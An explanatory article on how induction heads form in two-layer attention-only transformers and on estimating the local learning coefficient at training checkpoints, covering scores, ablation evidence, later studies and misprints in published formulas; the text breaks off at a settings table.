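# Induction head formation and the local learning coefficient in two-layer attention-only transformers

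## What is an induction head, and how is its formation measured?

An induction head is a part of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, that continues patterns from earlier in a text. If B followed A earlier and A appears again, the induction head makes the model more likely to predict B. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) found these heads while reverse-engineering very small transformers in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) linked them to in-context learning, the tendency of a model's predictions to improve as it reads further into a text.

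A freshly initialised network has no induction heads. They form within a fairly short window during training, which makes them a good test case for studying how structure arises in a neural network and how to detect it. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed their formation in a language model with two layers and about 3 million weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Alongside some older measures, they used the local learning coefficient (LLC), a quantity from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics. Roughly, it describes how freely the weights can vary around their current values without making the predictions worse. Whether the LLC detects the formation of induction heads, and whether it adds anything to the older measures, depends on what those measures track.

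### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are common words or fragments of rarer ones. Hoogland and colleagues' model has a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens and reads up to 1,024 of them at a time. The tokens it has read so far are its context. At each position, the model outputs a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

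Training pushes up the probability of the token that really comes next. The loss measures the remaining error: it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token, and its unit is the nat. A probability of one half costs 0.69 nats. Guessing evenly among 5,000 tokens costs about 8.5. Averaged over $n$ texts of $K$ tokens each, the loss of a model with weights $w$ is

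$$\ell_n(w)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}-\ln p_w\big(t^i_{k+1}\mid t^i_1,\dots,t^i_k\big),$$

where $t^i_k$ is the $k$-th token of the $i$-th text. An average improvement of 0.1 nats means that the model gives the right token about 10% more probability, in the geometric mean. During training researchers save copies of the weights, or checkpoints, and by computing the same score at each checkpoint they get a curve of how the model developed.

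The easiest way for a model to lower its loss is to learn which tokens tend to follow which. A bigram is a pair of consecutive tokens, and bigram statistics are the frequencies with which one token follows another in the training data. For example, "Obama" is a good guess after "Barack". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens. "Linux" is a 3-gram for Hoogland and colleagues' model because their tokenizer splits it into "L", "in" and "ux". The model stores these statistics in its weights, so they are the same whatever text it is reading. They are little help in predicting an unusual surname that was rare in the training data. To predict that surname the second time it appears in a text, the model has to use the first appearance.

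### Inside an attention-only transformer

Ordinary transformers alternate attention layers, which move information between positions, with multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process each position separately. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLP layers, mostly because they had made much less progress in understanding them. Hoogland and colleagues kept this attention-only design to compare their results with the earlier work.

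Each position in the text has its own vector, called the residual stream, which is a list of 256 numbers in this model. An embedding first writes the token's identity into the stream. Each attention head then reads from the stream and adds its output to it, and at the end an unembedding converts the result into logits. The stream does no computation itself, and Elhage and colleagues think of it as a communication channel. Because heads only add to the stream, one head can write into a subspace (some of the directions in the 256-dimensional space) while leaving the other directions almost unchanged. A head in the next layer can then read from just that subspace.

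The model can use earlier tokens only through its attention heads. Without them, only the embedding and unembedding remain, so each prediction depends only on the current token, and the best the model can do is reproduce bigram statistics.

A head has four sets of weights. The query weights $W_Q$ turn the vector at the current position into a query. The key weights $W_K$ turn the vector at the current position, and at each earlier one, into a key. The better a key matches the query (the larger their dot product), the more attention the head pays to the position that the key belongs to, with a softmax scaling the amounts so that they add up to one. The value weights $W_V$ then pick out what to take from each position, and the output weights $W_O$ write the attention-weighted mixture into the residual stream at the current position. Leaving aside normalisation and constant factors:

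$$A_{ij}=\mathrm{softmax}_j\big(x_i^{\top}W_Q^{\top}W_K\,x_j\big),\qquad h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j .$$

Here $x_i$ is the vector at position $i$, $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$, and $h(x)_i$ is what the head adds at position $i$. The weights affect the head's output only through two products, and an induction head needs both to be right. $W_{QK}=W_Q^{\top}W_K$ determines where the head attends, and $W_{OV}=W_OW_V$ determines what information it moves from those positions.

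The model has eight heads in each of its two layers. The usual notation is layer:head, counting from zero, so 0:1 is the second head of the first layer and 1:7 is the last head of the second. (Hoogland and colleagues count from one, and their 2:8 is 1:7 here.)

### The circuit at work on "Dursley"

The standard example is the opening of the first Harry Potter book, which mentions "Mr and Mrs Dursley" and, two sentences later, "Mr Dursley". Hoogland and colleagues' tokenizer splits the surname into D/urs/ley. When the model reads the second "D", many tokens could follow according to bigram statistics, but the earlier "D" in this text was followed by "urs".

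The work starts in the first layer, with a previous-token head. At every position this head attends to the token just before and copies that token's identity into a separate subspace of the residual stream. After the first layer, then, each position holds two pieces of information (treating "Mr" and "Mrs" as single tokens for simplicity):

| Position | The token itself | Record of the token before |
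|---|---|---|
| First "D" | D | Mrs |
| First "urs" | urs | D |
| First "ley" | ley | urs |
| Second "D" | D | Mr |

The induction head is in the second layer. At the second "D", its query comes from the middle column and represents "D", while its keys come from the right-hand column. The only matching key is at "urs", where the record is "D", so the head attends there. The key at the first "D" doesn't match because its record is "Mrs". The central trick, as Elhage and colleagues call it, is that the keys are shifted by one token, so a search for the current token finds the token that followed it earlier.

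To copy the token, the value weights read the middle column again, which contains "urs", and the output weights raise the logit of "urs". Once the model has read the second "urs", the same process repeats one step further on, with the record at "ley", and the model completes the name. Previous-token heads and induction heads that work together in this way form the induction circuit.

The rule is crude and can make predictions worse. In the passage, "Dursley" follows both early mentions of "Mrs", so when "Mrs Potter" first appears, a model with induction heads wrongly predicts another "D". Olsson and colleagues found that the loss on the token after "Mrs" in "Mrs Potter" rose as induction heads formed.

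Trained heads also match the table only approximately. In a comment published with Olsson and colleagues' paper, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported replacing trained heads' attention patterns with idealised ones and measuring how much of each head's contribution to the loss remained. Exact attention to the previous token recovered 99% of the previous-token head's contribution. For the induction head, the simple rule (attend to exact matches, otherwise to the first token) recovered only about 65%, and letting it match two tokens in a row added another 10%. The circuit above is therefore a very good description of the previous-token head and a decent first approximation of the induction head.

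### Why one layer is not enough

An attention score depends on the vectors at the current position and the position attended to. In the first layer, those vectors contain only each token's identity and position in the sequence. Nothing at "urs" indicates that "D" came before it, so a first-layer head at the second "D" would give "urs" the same score whatever token preceded it. Adding more heads to the layer does not help, because they all read the same input and none can use another's output. Information about the preceding token has to be in the residual stream before the induction head computes its keys, which requires an earlier layer.

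One-layer models have a partial substitute for induction heads. Elhage and colleagues show that their heads store skip-trigrams, rules of the form "if A appeared earlier and the current token is B, raise the probability of C". Some of these resemble induction. For example, when the current token is "R", certain heads attend to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the probability of "alph". But each rule applies only to particular tokens and has to be learned from the training data. Induction heads also work on sequences unlike anything in training. When Elhage and colleagues gave their two-layer model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, its induction heads still attended to the right places.

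The limit applies to the ordinary architecture. Olsson and colleagues also built a variant in which each key blends the current token's key with the previous token's, so a single layer has the information it would otherwise lack.

Induction heads can also work without a shifted key. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a circuit that uses positions instead. An earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and retrieves their position, and the induction head shifts that position forward by one and attends to the result. This changes the induction head's query rather than its key, so a measure based only on keys would miss it.

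### Which token does the head attend to?

Sources describe induction heads in conflicting ways, and the difference affects what the scores mean. Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by two properties, which they test on repeated sequences of random tokens. The first is copying, which means the head raises the logit of whatever token it attends to. The second is prefix matching, in which the head attends to the token that would come next if the pattern repeated. If "Mrs D urs" appeared earlier and the current token is "D", that token is "urs". They state this correctly in one sentence, but the formal definition just before it says the head attends to earlier tokens that "were followed by" the current one, which would be "Mrs". A correction in September 2022 introduced this error by replacing the original wording, "preceded by", which was right.

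Hoogland and colleagues give a third version in their appendix, where prefix matching is attention from the second [A] back to the first [A], which is "D" in the example. The correct target is [B], the token after the first [A], which is "urs". *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2024) describes the same model and gives the correct target.

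This is probably an error in the description, not in the measurement. Hoogland and colleagues built their test sequences so that [B] comes right after the first [A] and appears nowhere else, which would be pointless if the score ignored [B]. The heads that stand out on their score, 1:6 and 1:7, are also the ones that Wang and colleagues classify as induction heads, using a procedure that checks whether a head attends most strongly to [B].

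### The four scores

Hoogland and colleagues track the induction circuit with four numbers. The table gives prefix matching in its corrected form.

| Score | What it looks at | Test data | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Attention | 10,000 random sequences of 16 to 64 tokens | Average attention from the last token to the one before it |
| Prefix-matching | Attention | 10,000 random sequences of 128 tokens, with one [A] in each half and [B] right after the first | Average attention from the second [A] to [B] |
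| In-context learning (ICL) | Behaviour | 100,000 rows of held-out text | Average loss at the 500th token minus average loss at the 50th |
| K-composition | Weights | None | How strongly a later head's keys read from what an earlier head writes |

Both attention scores use sequences of random tokens. On real text, a head could attend to "urs" because "urs" plausibly follows "D", without doing any matching, and random sequences remove that cue. Both scores run from 0 to 1. A head that spread its attention evenly would get about 0.01 on prefix matching and between 0.02 and 0.06 on the previous-token score, so a trained head that matches prefixes or attends to the previous token is easy to spot.

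Prefix matching covers only half of the definition, because a head can attend to the right token and then fail to copy it. Olsson and colleagues measured copying separately. In their larger models, they found a few heads that score well on prefix matching but *lower* the logit of the token they attend to. Hoogland and colleagues did not include a copying score, so their evidence that the heads copy is indirect. It comes from the ICL score and from sample texts in which the model gets better at predicting "Dursley" after the name first appears.

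The ICL score is computed from the model's output, without reference to any head. If the loss is 4.0 nats at the 50th token and 3.7 at the 500th, the score is −0.3. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the extra context. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the two positions are somewhat arbitrary, but they found that other choices led to the same conclusions. A bigger problem is that the score is a difference, so a model can improve at every position without changing its score, and the score can become more negative when the model gets worse. When Olsson and colleagues disabled heads other than the induction heads, in-context learning by this measure mostly increased. Their explanation is that disabling these heads made ordinary predictions worse, which left more tokens that context could help predict. The score also reflects any use of context, including the simple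 copying that one-layer models can do.

K-composition needs no text at all. For an earlier head $h_1$ and a later head $h_2$ it is

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\,W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{h_2}\rVert_F\;\lVert W_{OV}^{h_1}\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product in the numerator passes the earlier head's output into the key side of the later head. If $h_1$ writes into directions that the keys of $h_2$ ignore, the product is close to zero; the more the two line up, the larger the score, up to a maximum of 1. There are matching scores for queries (Q-composition) and values (V-composition).

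For randomly oriented matrices in a 256-dimensional residual stream, the ratio is around $1/\sqrt{256}$, or 0.06, so even two unrelated heads score above zero. Elhage and colleagues subtract a random baseline of this kind, but Hoogland and colleagues' formula does not. A change over training, or a gap between pairs of heads, is therefore more informative than the raw value in Hoogland and colleagues' curves.

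A high score is not specific to induction either. Elhage and colleagues first published a diagram in which their model's induction heads composed only with a single previous-token head. They later found a bug in their software that multiplied the matrices in the wrong order, which filtered out other kinds of composition. The corrected diagram still has the strong link to the previous-token head, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

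## What did the first reports show about the sudden appearance of induction heads?

The claim that induction heads appear suddenly comes from Olsson and colleagues, who followed one training run for each of 34 transformers. Twelve were small models of one to six layers, half of them attention-only and half with MLP layers. Six were full-scale models, from 4 layers and 13 million weights to 40 layers and 13 billion weights. Most of the rest were versions of the small models trained on a dataset of internet books.

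In every model with more than one layer, several things changed together during a short stretch early in training. Olsson and colleagues called this the phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They placed it between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is about 1 to 2% of the way through training for the large models.

### What changed in the window

In-context learning improved abruptly during the window. Before it, the loss largely stopped falling after about the 50th token of a text, and the loss at the 500th token was less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards, the loss kept falling beyond the 50th token, and the gap between the two positions stayed at about 0.4 nats (an ICL score of −0.4) for the rest of training.

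The training loss curve had a visible bump. A loss curve normally flattens as training goes on, but here, and only here, it became steeper for a while before flattening again. The curve averages over a huge number of tokens, so a change has to affect many of them to be visible, and learning arithmetic, for example, would barely show.

The models' predictions also began to change in a different direction. Olsson and colleagues recorded the loss on one token from each of 10,000 texts, giving a list of 10,000 losses for every checkpoint. They then used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which such lists vary most. When they plotted the checkpoints along the first two directions, the models' paths through training turned sharply in the window.

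In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply, which means that induction heads were forming. Olsson and colleagues had defined the window using the ICL score alone, so the fact that the other curves also changed within it is a real finding.

Unlike the deeper models, the one-layer models had no bump, no turn, no induction heads and very little in-context learning. This fits the argument that an induction head needs an earlier layer to supply its keys, although one-layer models could differ from deeper ones for many other reasons. A one-layer model with blended keys did go through the phase change, which is better evidence for the argument.

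### The small attention-only models

The evidence is strongest for the small attention-only models. Olsson and colleagues saved 200 checkpoints of each, one every 50 steps, enough to show the shape of each curve. In these models the phase change came at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, somewhat earlier than the headline figure.

With the earlier date, the phase change in the small models overlaps with the first 1.5 billion tokens of training, when the learning rate (the size of each training step) was still ramping up. This conflicts with their statement that the window doesn't coincide with any scheduled change in the training settings. The ramp can't be the whole cause, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and no phase change, but it could have affected the timing.

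To find out whether induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning, Olsson and colleagues removed (ablated) heads one at a time. They ran a checkpoint once and recorded where every head attended. Then they ran it again with one head's output set to zero and all the recorded attention patterns held fixed. They did this more than 50,000 times across their small models.

In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing an induction head changed the losses on individual tokens in roughly the opposite direction to the phase change.

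A previous-token head affects the induction head by changing where it attends. Because the second run holds the attention patterns fixed, it preserves this effect even when the previous-token head is removed. These ablations therefore measure what induction heads contribute to the predictions, but not how much those heads depend on previous-token heads.

Ablation is easy to interpret in these models because, apart from normalisation, the logits are a sum of one term from each head and one term that depends only on the current token. The logits are not such a sum in models with MLP layers. Removing a head in those models changes the input to later MLP layers, which may disrupt them for reasons unrelated to the head's normal function. An MLP layer might also use two heads but work reasonably well with either one, so removing just one would make that head look unimportant.

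Even the small models showed some oddities. Late in training, the six-layer attention-only model developed a head that was not an induction head, yet removing it also looked like reversing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLP layers, removing one of the induction heads changed the ICL score in the opposite direction from removing the others. Olsson and colleagues couldn't explain either result.

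### How strong is the evidence?

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence that induction heads are the mechanism behind in-context learning, which is a broader claim than that they form suddenly. They list the best argument available for each group of models.

| Claim | Small attention-only models | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads account for some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
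| Induction heads account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

The grades for causal evidence rest mainly on ablations, which Olsson and colleagues did not run on the full-scale models because of the cost. For those models, the main evidence is that changes happened at the same time, but the timing is coarse. Each large model had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. A window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling, so it contains about one checkpoint, and changes that happened one after another within it would look simultaneous.

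A common cause is also possible. The phase change might be when a model learns to pass information between heads in different layers, with induction heads as just one result. Larger models have more heads, which leaves more room for other results. Olsson and colleagues considered this the most compelling alternative to their hypothesis.

In the first reports, the case that induction heads account for much of in-context learning in large models relied partly on examples. One head in the 40-layer model passed the tests for an induction head and also attended to the matching words in a translated sentence. Another put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines that followed the same abstract pattern as the current one. These examples show that induction heads can do more than literal copying, but a few examples can't establish how much of in-context learning induction heads account for.

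Later work has narrowed the claim for models with MLP layers. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports removing the strongest induction head from small open models and comparing the effect on a copying task with the effect of removing random heads. The effect was statistically significant in three models, OPT-125M and two Pythia models, but weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP block in the same layer hurt copying performance at least as much. That comparison is a bit unfair, since an MLP block is a much larger part of the model and other induction heads may compensate for a missing one. Still, the result is much less clear than in attention-only models.

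Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, changed the training instead. They trained two models with 1 billion weights each on the same text, one of them in the ordinary way. For the other, they left a token out of the loss whenever it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the context, which excluded 31.7% of tokens. Learning to copy would therefore reduce the second model's loss much less.

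The model trained with certain tokens left out never went through the abrupt transition. Only one of its 128 heads ever scored above 0.8 on prefix matching, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. Leaving out the same number of tokens at random had almost no effect on copying, so the smaller training signal didn't cause the result.

But the model with the altered loss still learned from context in other ways. Şahin and colleagues tested both models on 34 tasks that require more than copying, such as naming a country's capital after a few examples with other countries. The altered model got 19.5% right and the ordinary one 20.6%. Some of the ordinary model's correct answers came from prompts in which the answer appeared among the examples. Excluding those prompts, the altered model got 22.1% right and the ordinary one 15.1%.

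Şahin and colleagues also recomputed the gap in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens using only tokens that copying can't predict. The sudden jump disappeared, even in the ordinary model. So the jump in the ICL score seems to come mostly from the model learning to copy, and other kinds of in-context learning don't need copying. Both models score low on these tasks. The main comparison uses one run of each model, though two other pairs of runs gave similar results.

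This weakens the hypothesis that induction heads explain most in-context learning in large models, but not the finding that they form abruptly in ordinary training. If anything, it explains why the ICL score detects their formation well.

### When do induction heads form in larger models?

Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined checkpoints of three public models. Pythia 1B was trained on the Pile dataset, while OLMo 1B and OLMoE were trained on the DCLM dataset. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that has 7 billion weights but uses only about 1 billion of them for each token.

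Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave the correct earlier token at least 50 times as much attention as a baseline for other positions. For comparison, Xu tracked attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text, whatever the text contains.

| Model | Dataset | At least three induction heads by | Previous checkpoint examined | At least half of all heads are attention sinks by |
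|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | The Pile | 6 billion tokens | 1.1 billion | 300 billion |
| OLMo 1B | DCLM | 23 billion tokens | 10 billion | 264 billion |
| OLMoE | DCLM | 20 billion tokens | None | 419 billion |

According to Xu, the induction circuit reaches its final size by about 6 billion tokens on the Pile and 20 to 23 billion on DCLM. These figures are upper limits, and the difference between them is less certain than it looks. The figure for OLMoE is its earliest public checkpoint, where the circuit was already present. In Pythia, a separate measurement at step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) found a head well above the threshold, so the first induction heads formed earlier than the table suggests, around when Olsson and colleagues would predict.

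OLMo is the best evidence for later formation on DCLM, but two of the three heads in its final circuit had already passed the threshold at 10 billion tokens. Xu's figures for OLMo also conflict. One table shows three heads above the threshold at 23 billion tokens, and Xu says that no head dropped out between then and the end of training, but another table shows the last of the final three crossing only at the end.

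The gap between induction heads and attention sinks is much clearer. In the two DCLM models, sinks took 11 and 21 times as many tokens to make up half of all heads as the induction circuit took to form. "The phase transition in attention" could therefore refer to either event. This doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues, who didn't measure attention sinks, but it does mean that attention as a whole keeps changing after their phase change.

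The two events can also differ in sharpness. In OLMo, the share of heads that were attention sinks jumped from 7% to 70% between two neighbouring checkpoints. In OLMoE, which used the same dataset, it rose gradually, from 4% at 20 billion tokens to 42% at 104 billion and 76% at the end. The rise was also gradual in Pythia. Architecture seems to affect the sharpness, and perhaps data does too, but it is hard to be sure with one run of each model. Xu's checkpoints are too far apart to show how sharply the *induction* heads formed.

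Better evidence on that comes from Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained models with different batch sizes (the number of sequences in each training step) and context lengths, and added six Pythia models to their analysis. The number of training tokens $N$ at which prefix matching began to rise closely followed

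$$N\approx e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion weights.

For Pythia's batch size of 1,024 and context length of 2,048, the formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens, which fits Xu's finer measurement. It is less accurate for the small models of Olsson and colleagues, which used contexts of 8,192 tokens and about a million tokens per step. The formula gives about 0.4 billion tokens for these models, but the phase change came at 1 to 3 billion. The slow ramp in their learning rate might explain some of the delay, but that is a guess.

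Aoyama and colleagues also found that the data affects how sharply induction heads form. When more of the training passages contained a repeated bigram, prefix matching rose more steeply, but the start of the rise didn't change significantly. With shorter contexts, the rise was less steep and began after more training steps but fewer total tokens. With contexts of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads didn't form. The transition is therefore abrupt under common training conditions, but other conditions can soften or prevent it.

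The heads responsible for induction also change after the circuit forms, though the model keeps the ability. Xu found that of all the heads in the first or final set of induction heads, only about a third were in both. OLMoE's two strongest early heads had almost completely lost the induction pattern by the end of training. In Pythia, removing the early heads that later faded cut accuracy on an induction task by 10 percentage points when those heads first formed, but had no effect on accuracy by the end of training.

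### One event or several?

The loss, the ICL score and the attention patterns all change in the same window, but this doesn't prove that the change is a single event. Aoyama and colleagues compared several measures of induction in one model and found that most of them moved together, while accuracy at completing repeated sequences improved slightly later. This could mean that heads learn where to attend before the model makes full use of them. The delay could also come from how accuracy is measured. Accuracy counts only the model's top-ranked token, so it stays at zero even if the right token rises from last place to second.

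A sharp change in the whole model, such as a bump in the loss curve, can come from gradual changes in its parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), cites controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues in which many heads gradually became more induction-like. Their contributions added up, and the total changed abruptly.

The older measures are even weaker evidence about what happens *before* the window. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that breakthroughs are frequent throughout training and that averaging hides them behind a smooth loss curve. They split changes in the loss by the directions in which the weights were moving, then grouped examples whose losses changed in similar ways. This revealed sudden improvements on particular groups of examples in both arithmetic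 and English text.

Because the ICL score is a difference between two losses, it could stay flat while a model learned a lot about common phrases. The prefix matching score is even narrower, since it measures only one attention pattern, which someone had to know about in advance. A head that is only partway to being useful may score close to zero.

Xu's data contains a possible example. For each head, Xu calculated a participation ratio, which is roughly the number of independent directions that the head's outputs spread across over many different sequences. In the head that became Pythia's strongest induction head, this ratio rose from 2.6 to 27 between 0.13 and 0.54 billion tokens, while the head was still giving the induction target less attention than the baseline. All ten final induction heads that Xu sampled across the three models had a raised participation ratio by the time they passed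 the induction threshold, and usually one or two checkpoints earlier. Something in these heads had changed before the induction pattern appeared, but it need not have been a step towards induction, because heads with other specialities also have high participation ratios.

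## What is the local learning coefficient, and how is it estimated at a checkpoint?

The LLC depends only on how the loss changes when the weights change, so in principle it can respond to structure that nobody has thought to test for. The prefix-matching score, by contrast, requires a researcher to choose an attention pattern in advance. But the LLC is one number for the whole model, so it doesn't show what changed.

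The learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman et al., 2023) adapts it to the neighbourhood of a single setting of the weights and proposes a way to estimate it in large networks.

### Volume near a minimum

Let $w^*$ be a local minimum of the loss, a setting of the weights with no better setting nearby. The loss here is the population loss $\ell(w)$, the average over all the text that the data source could produce. Take a small ball around $w^*$, and let $V(\epsilon)$ be the volume of the weights in that ball whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum. As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards zero,

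$$V(\epsilon)\approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}\left(\ln\tfrac{1}{\epsilon}\right)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent $\lambda$ is the LLC, $c$ is a positive constant, and $m$ is a positive integer called the multiplicity. When $m=1$, the logarithm drops out, and halving $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by $2^{-\lambda}$. When the LLC is low, the volume shrinks slowly because the weights can vary in many ways with little increase in loss, and such a minimum is called degenerate.

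The simplest case is one weight with loss $w^2$. The loss is below $\epsilon$ when $w$ is between $-\sqrt{\epsilon}$ and $\sqrt{\epsilon}$, an interval of length $2\epsilon^{1/2}$, so the LLC is 1/2. With $d$ such weights and a loss of $w_1^2+\dots+w_d^2$, each weight contributes a factor of $\epsilon^{1/2}$ to the volume, so the LLC is $d/2$. A weight that doesn't affect the loss contributes 0, because its range doesn't shrink as $\epsilon$ does. If the loss rises as $w^4$, the interval has length $2\epsilon^{1/4}$ and the weight contributes 1/4.

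| Loss near the minimum | LLC | Why |
|---|---|---|
| $w_1^2+w_2^2+w_3^2$ | 3/2 | Three quadratic directions |
| $w_1^2+w_2^2$, with $w_3$ unused | 1 | The unused direction adds nothing |
| $w_1^2+w_2^4+w_3^4$ | 1 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/4 |
| $(w_1+w_2)^2$ | 1/2 | Opposite changes to the two weights cancel |
| $w_1^2w_2^4$ | 1/4 | The loss is zero along both axes, and the flatter factor determines the exponent |
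| $w_1^2w_2^2$ | 1/2 | Both factors give the same exponent, so $m=2$ and the logarithm appears |

Transformers commonly allow changes to some weights to cancel changes to others. For example, doubling a head's query weights and halving its key weights leaves its attention scores the same. If the loss rose quadratically and independently with each of the two-layer model's 3,355,016 weights, the LLC would be half the number of weights, or about 1.68 million. When Lau and colleagues trained this architecture ten times, the LLC estimates at the end of training were a tiny fraction of the number of weights.

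Curvature has no effect on the LLC. If the loss is $aw^2$, the interval has length $2\sqrt{\epsilon/a}$. Raising $a$ from 1 to 100 makes the interval ten times shorter at every $\epsilon$, but halving $\epsilon$ still shortens it by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. Curvature therefore changes the constant $c$ but not $\lambda$. For this reason, Hoogland and colleagues warn against thinking of the LLC as the breadth of a valley. More generally, Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates never alter the LLC, though they can greatly alter the curvature.

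The LLC can also be interpreted in bits. Specifying a region that takes up a fraction $f$ of the ball takes $-\log_2 f$ bits. Halving the remaining error $\epsilon$ multiplies the volume by about $2^{-\lambda}$, so specifying the smaller region takes about $\lambda$ more bits. With an LLC of 100, each halving requires roughly 100 more bits of precision in the weights.

These bits measure complexity for a particular architecture, which can differ from the complexity of the task. Lau and colleagues construct a one-weight model, $w^8f_1(x)+(1-w^8)f_2(x)$, where $f_1$ is a simple function and $f_2$ is a random lookup table. The simple function has an LLC of 1/2. The lookup table, at $w=0$, has an LLC of only 1/16 because small changes in $w$ there barely change the model. A rise in the LLC during training therefore means that the solution takes more precision to specify in that network, not necessarily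 that the network has learned something more complicated.

### From volume to average loss

The estimator samples weights near the checkpoint, favoring those with low loss, and averages their losses. It uses sampling because nobody can directly measure a volume in 3 million dimensions.

To see why this works, write $s=\ell(w)-\ell(w^*)$ for the excess loss. Ignoring the logarithm, the volume with excess loss below $s$ grows as $s^{\lambda}$, so the volume with excess loss close to $s$ is proportional to $s^{\lambda-1}$. Now sample weights with probability proportional to $e^{-ts}$, where a larger $t$ means a stronger preference for low loss. Their average excess loss is

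$$\mathbb{E}[s]=\frac{\int_0^\infty s^{\lambda}e^{-ts}\,ds}{\int_0^\infty s^{\lambda-1}e^{-ts}\,ds}=\frac{\lambda}{t}.$$

Multiplying the average by $t$ gives the LLC. In the estimator, $t$ is the product $n\beta$ of the number of data samples $n$ and the inverse temperature $\beta$:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*)=n\beta\left(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)]-\ell_n(w^*)\right).$$

Here $\ell_n$ is the loss on the available data. The average runs over weights drawn from the localized posterior,

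$$p(w)\propto\exp\left\{-n\beta\,\ell_n(w)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\right\}.$$

The first term makes weights with low loss more likely to be sampled. The second makes weights near the checkpoint more likely, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly it does so. Without the second term, the samples could come from anywhere in weight space.

The theory behind the estimator is incomplete. Watanabe proved that this kind of estimate approaches the true value as the dataset grows, if the samples stay inside a bounded neighbourhood and $\beta$ falls in proportion to $1/\ln n$. The estimator doesn't meet the first condition, because the Gaussian pull towards the checkpoint makes distant weights less likely but doesn't exclude them. Lau and colleagues conjecture that the pull gives the same result as a bounded neighbourhood for suitable values of $\gamma$, but they have no proof.

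At practical settings, the estimate also depends on curvature. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, give its exact value for a quadratic loss. In the notation used here,

$$\hat\lambda=\frac12\sum_i\frac{n\beta\,\mu_i}{n\beta\,\mu_i+\gamma},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the curvature in direction $i$. A direction counts for nearly 1/2 if its curvature is far above $\gamma/n\beta$ and for almost nothing if its curvature is far below. The two-layer model's settings ($\gamma=100$ and $n\beta=21.7$) put this crossover at a curvature of 4.6. A direction with curvature 46 contributes 0.45 and one with curvature 0.46 contributes 0.05, although both contribute exactly 1/2 to the true LLC. The estimate can therefore rise because directions have become steeper, even if the LLC is unchanged.

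### Deriving the sampling step

The usual sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). Each step moves the weights a little in the direction that makes them more probable and then adds random noise. With step size $\eta$,

$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{2}\nabla\ln p(w)+N(0,\eta),$$

where $N(0,\eta)$ is independent Gaussian noise of variance $\eta$ for each weight. The gradient of the log of the localized posterior is

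$$\nabla\ln p(w)=-n\beta\,\nabla\ell_n(w)-\gamma(w-w^*).$$

Computing the gradient on all the data at each step would be too slow, so SGLD uses a random batch of $m$ texts, with loss $\ell_m$. Substituting gives

$$\Delta w=-\frac{\eta}{2}\left[n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w)+\gamma(w-w^*)\right]+N(0,\eta).$$

The first term in the brackets moves the weights towards lower loss, the second pulls them back towards the checkpoint, and the noise spreads them out. The estimator reuses the batch losses from these steps to compute the average.

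Hoogland and colleagues print the update with a plus sign in front of the brackets and $\gamma/2$ in place of $\gamma$. Taken literally, this update would push the weights toward higher loss and away from the checkpoint. At their settings, the second term alone would multiply any displacement by 1.025 at each step, or about 140-fold over 200 steps. That formula could hardly have produced the stable estimates they report, so the plus sign is almost certainly a misprint. Lau and colleagues print the correct update.

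A second version, in Hoogland and colleagues' tuning guide, has the right sign for the pull but the wrong sign for the gradient, and it still halves $\gamma$. It is harder to tell whether the halving is only a misprint. If the code also halves $\gamma$, its effective value is 50, not 100.

### Settings and failure modes

Hoogland and colleagues used the same settings at every checkpoint of the two-layer model.

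| Setting | Value | What it controls |
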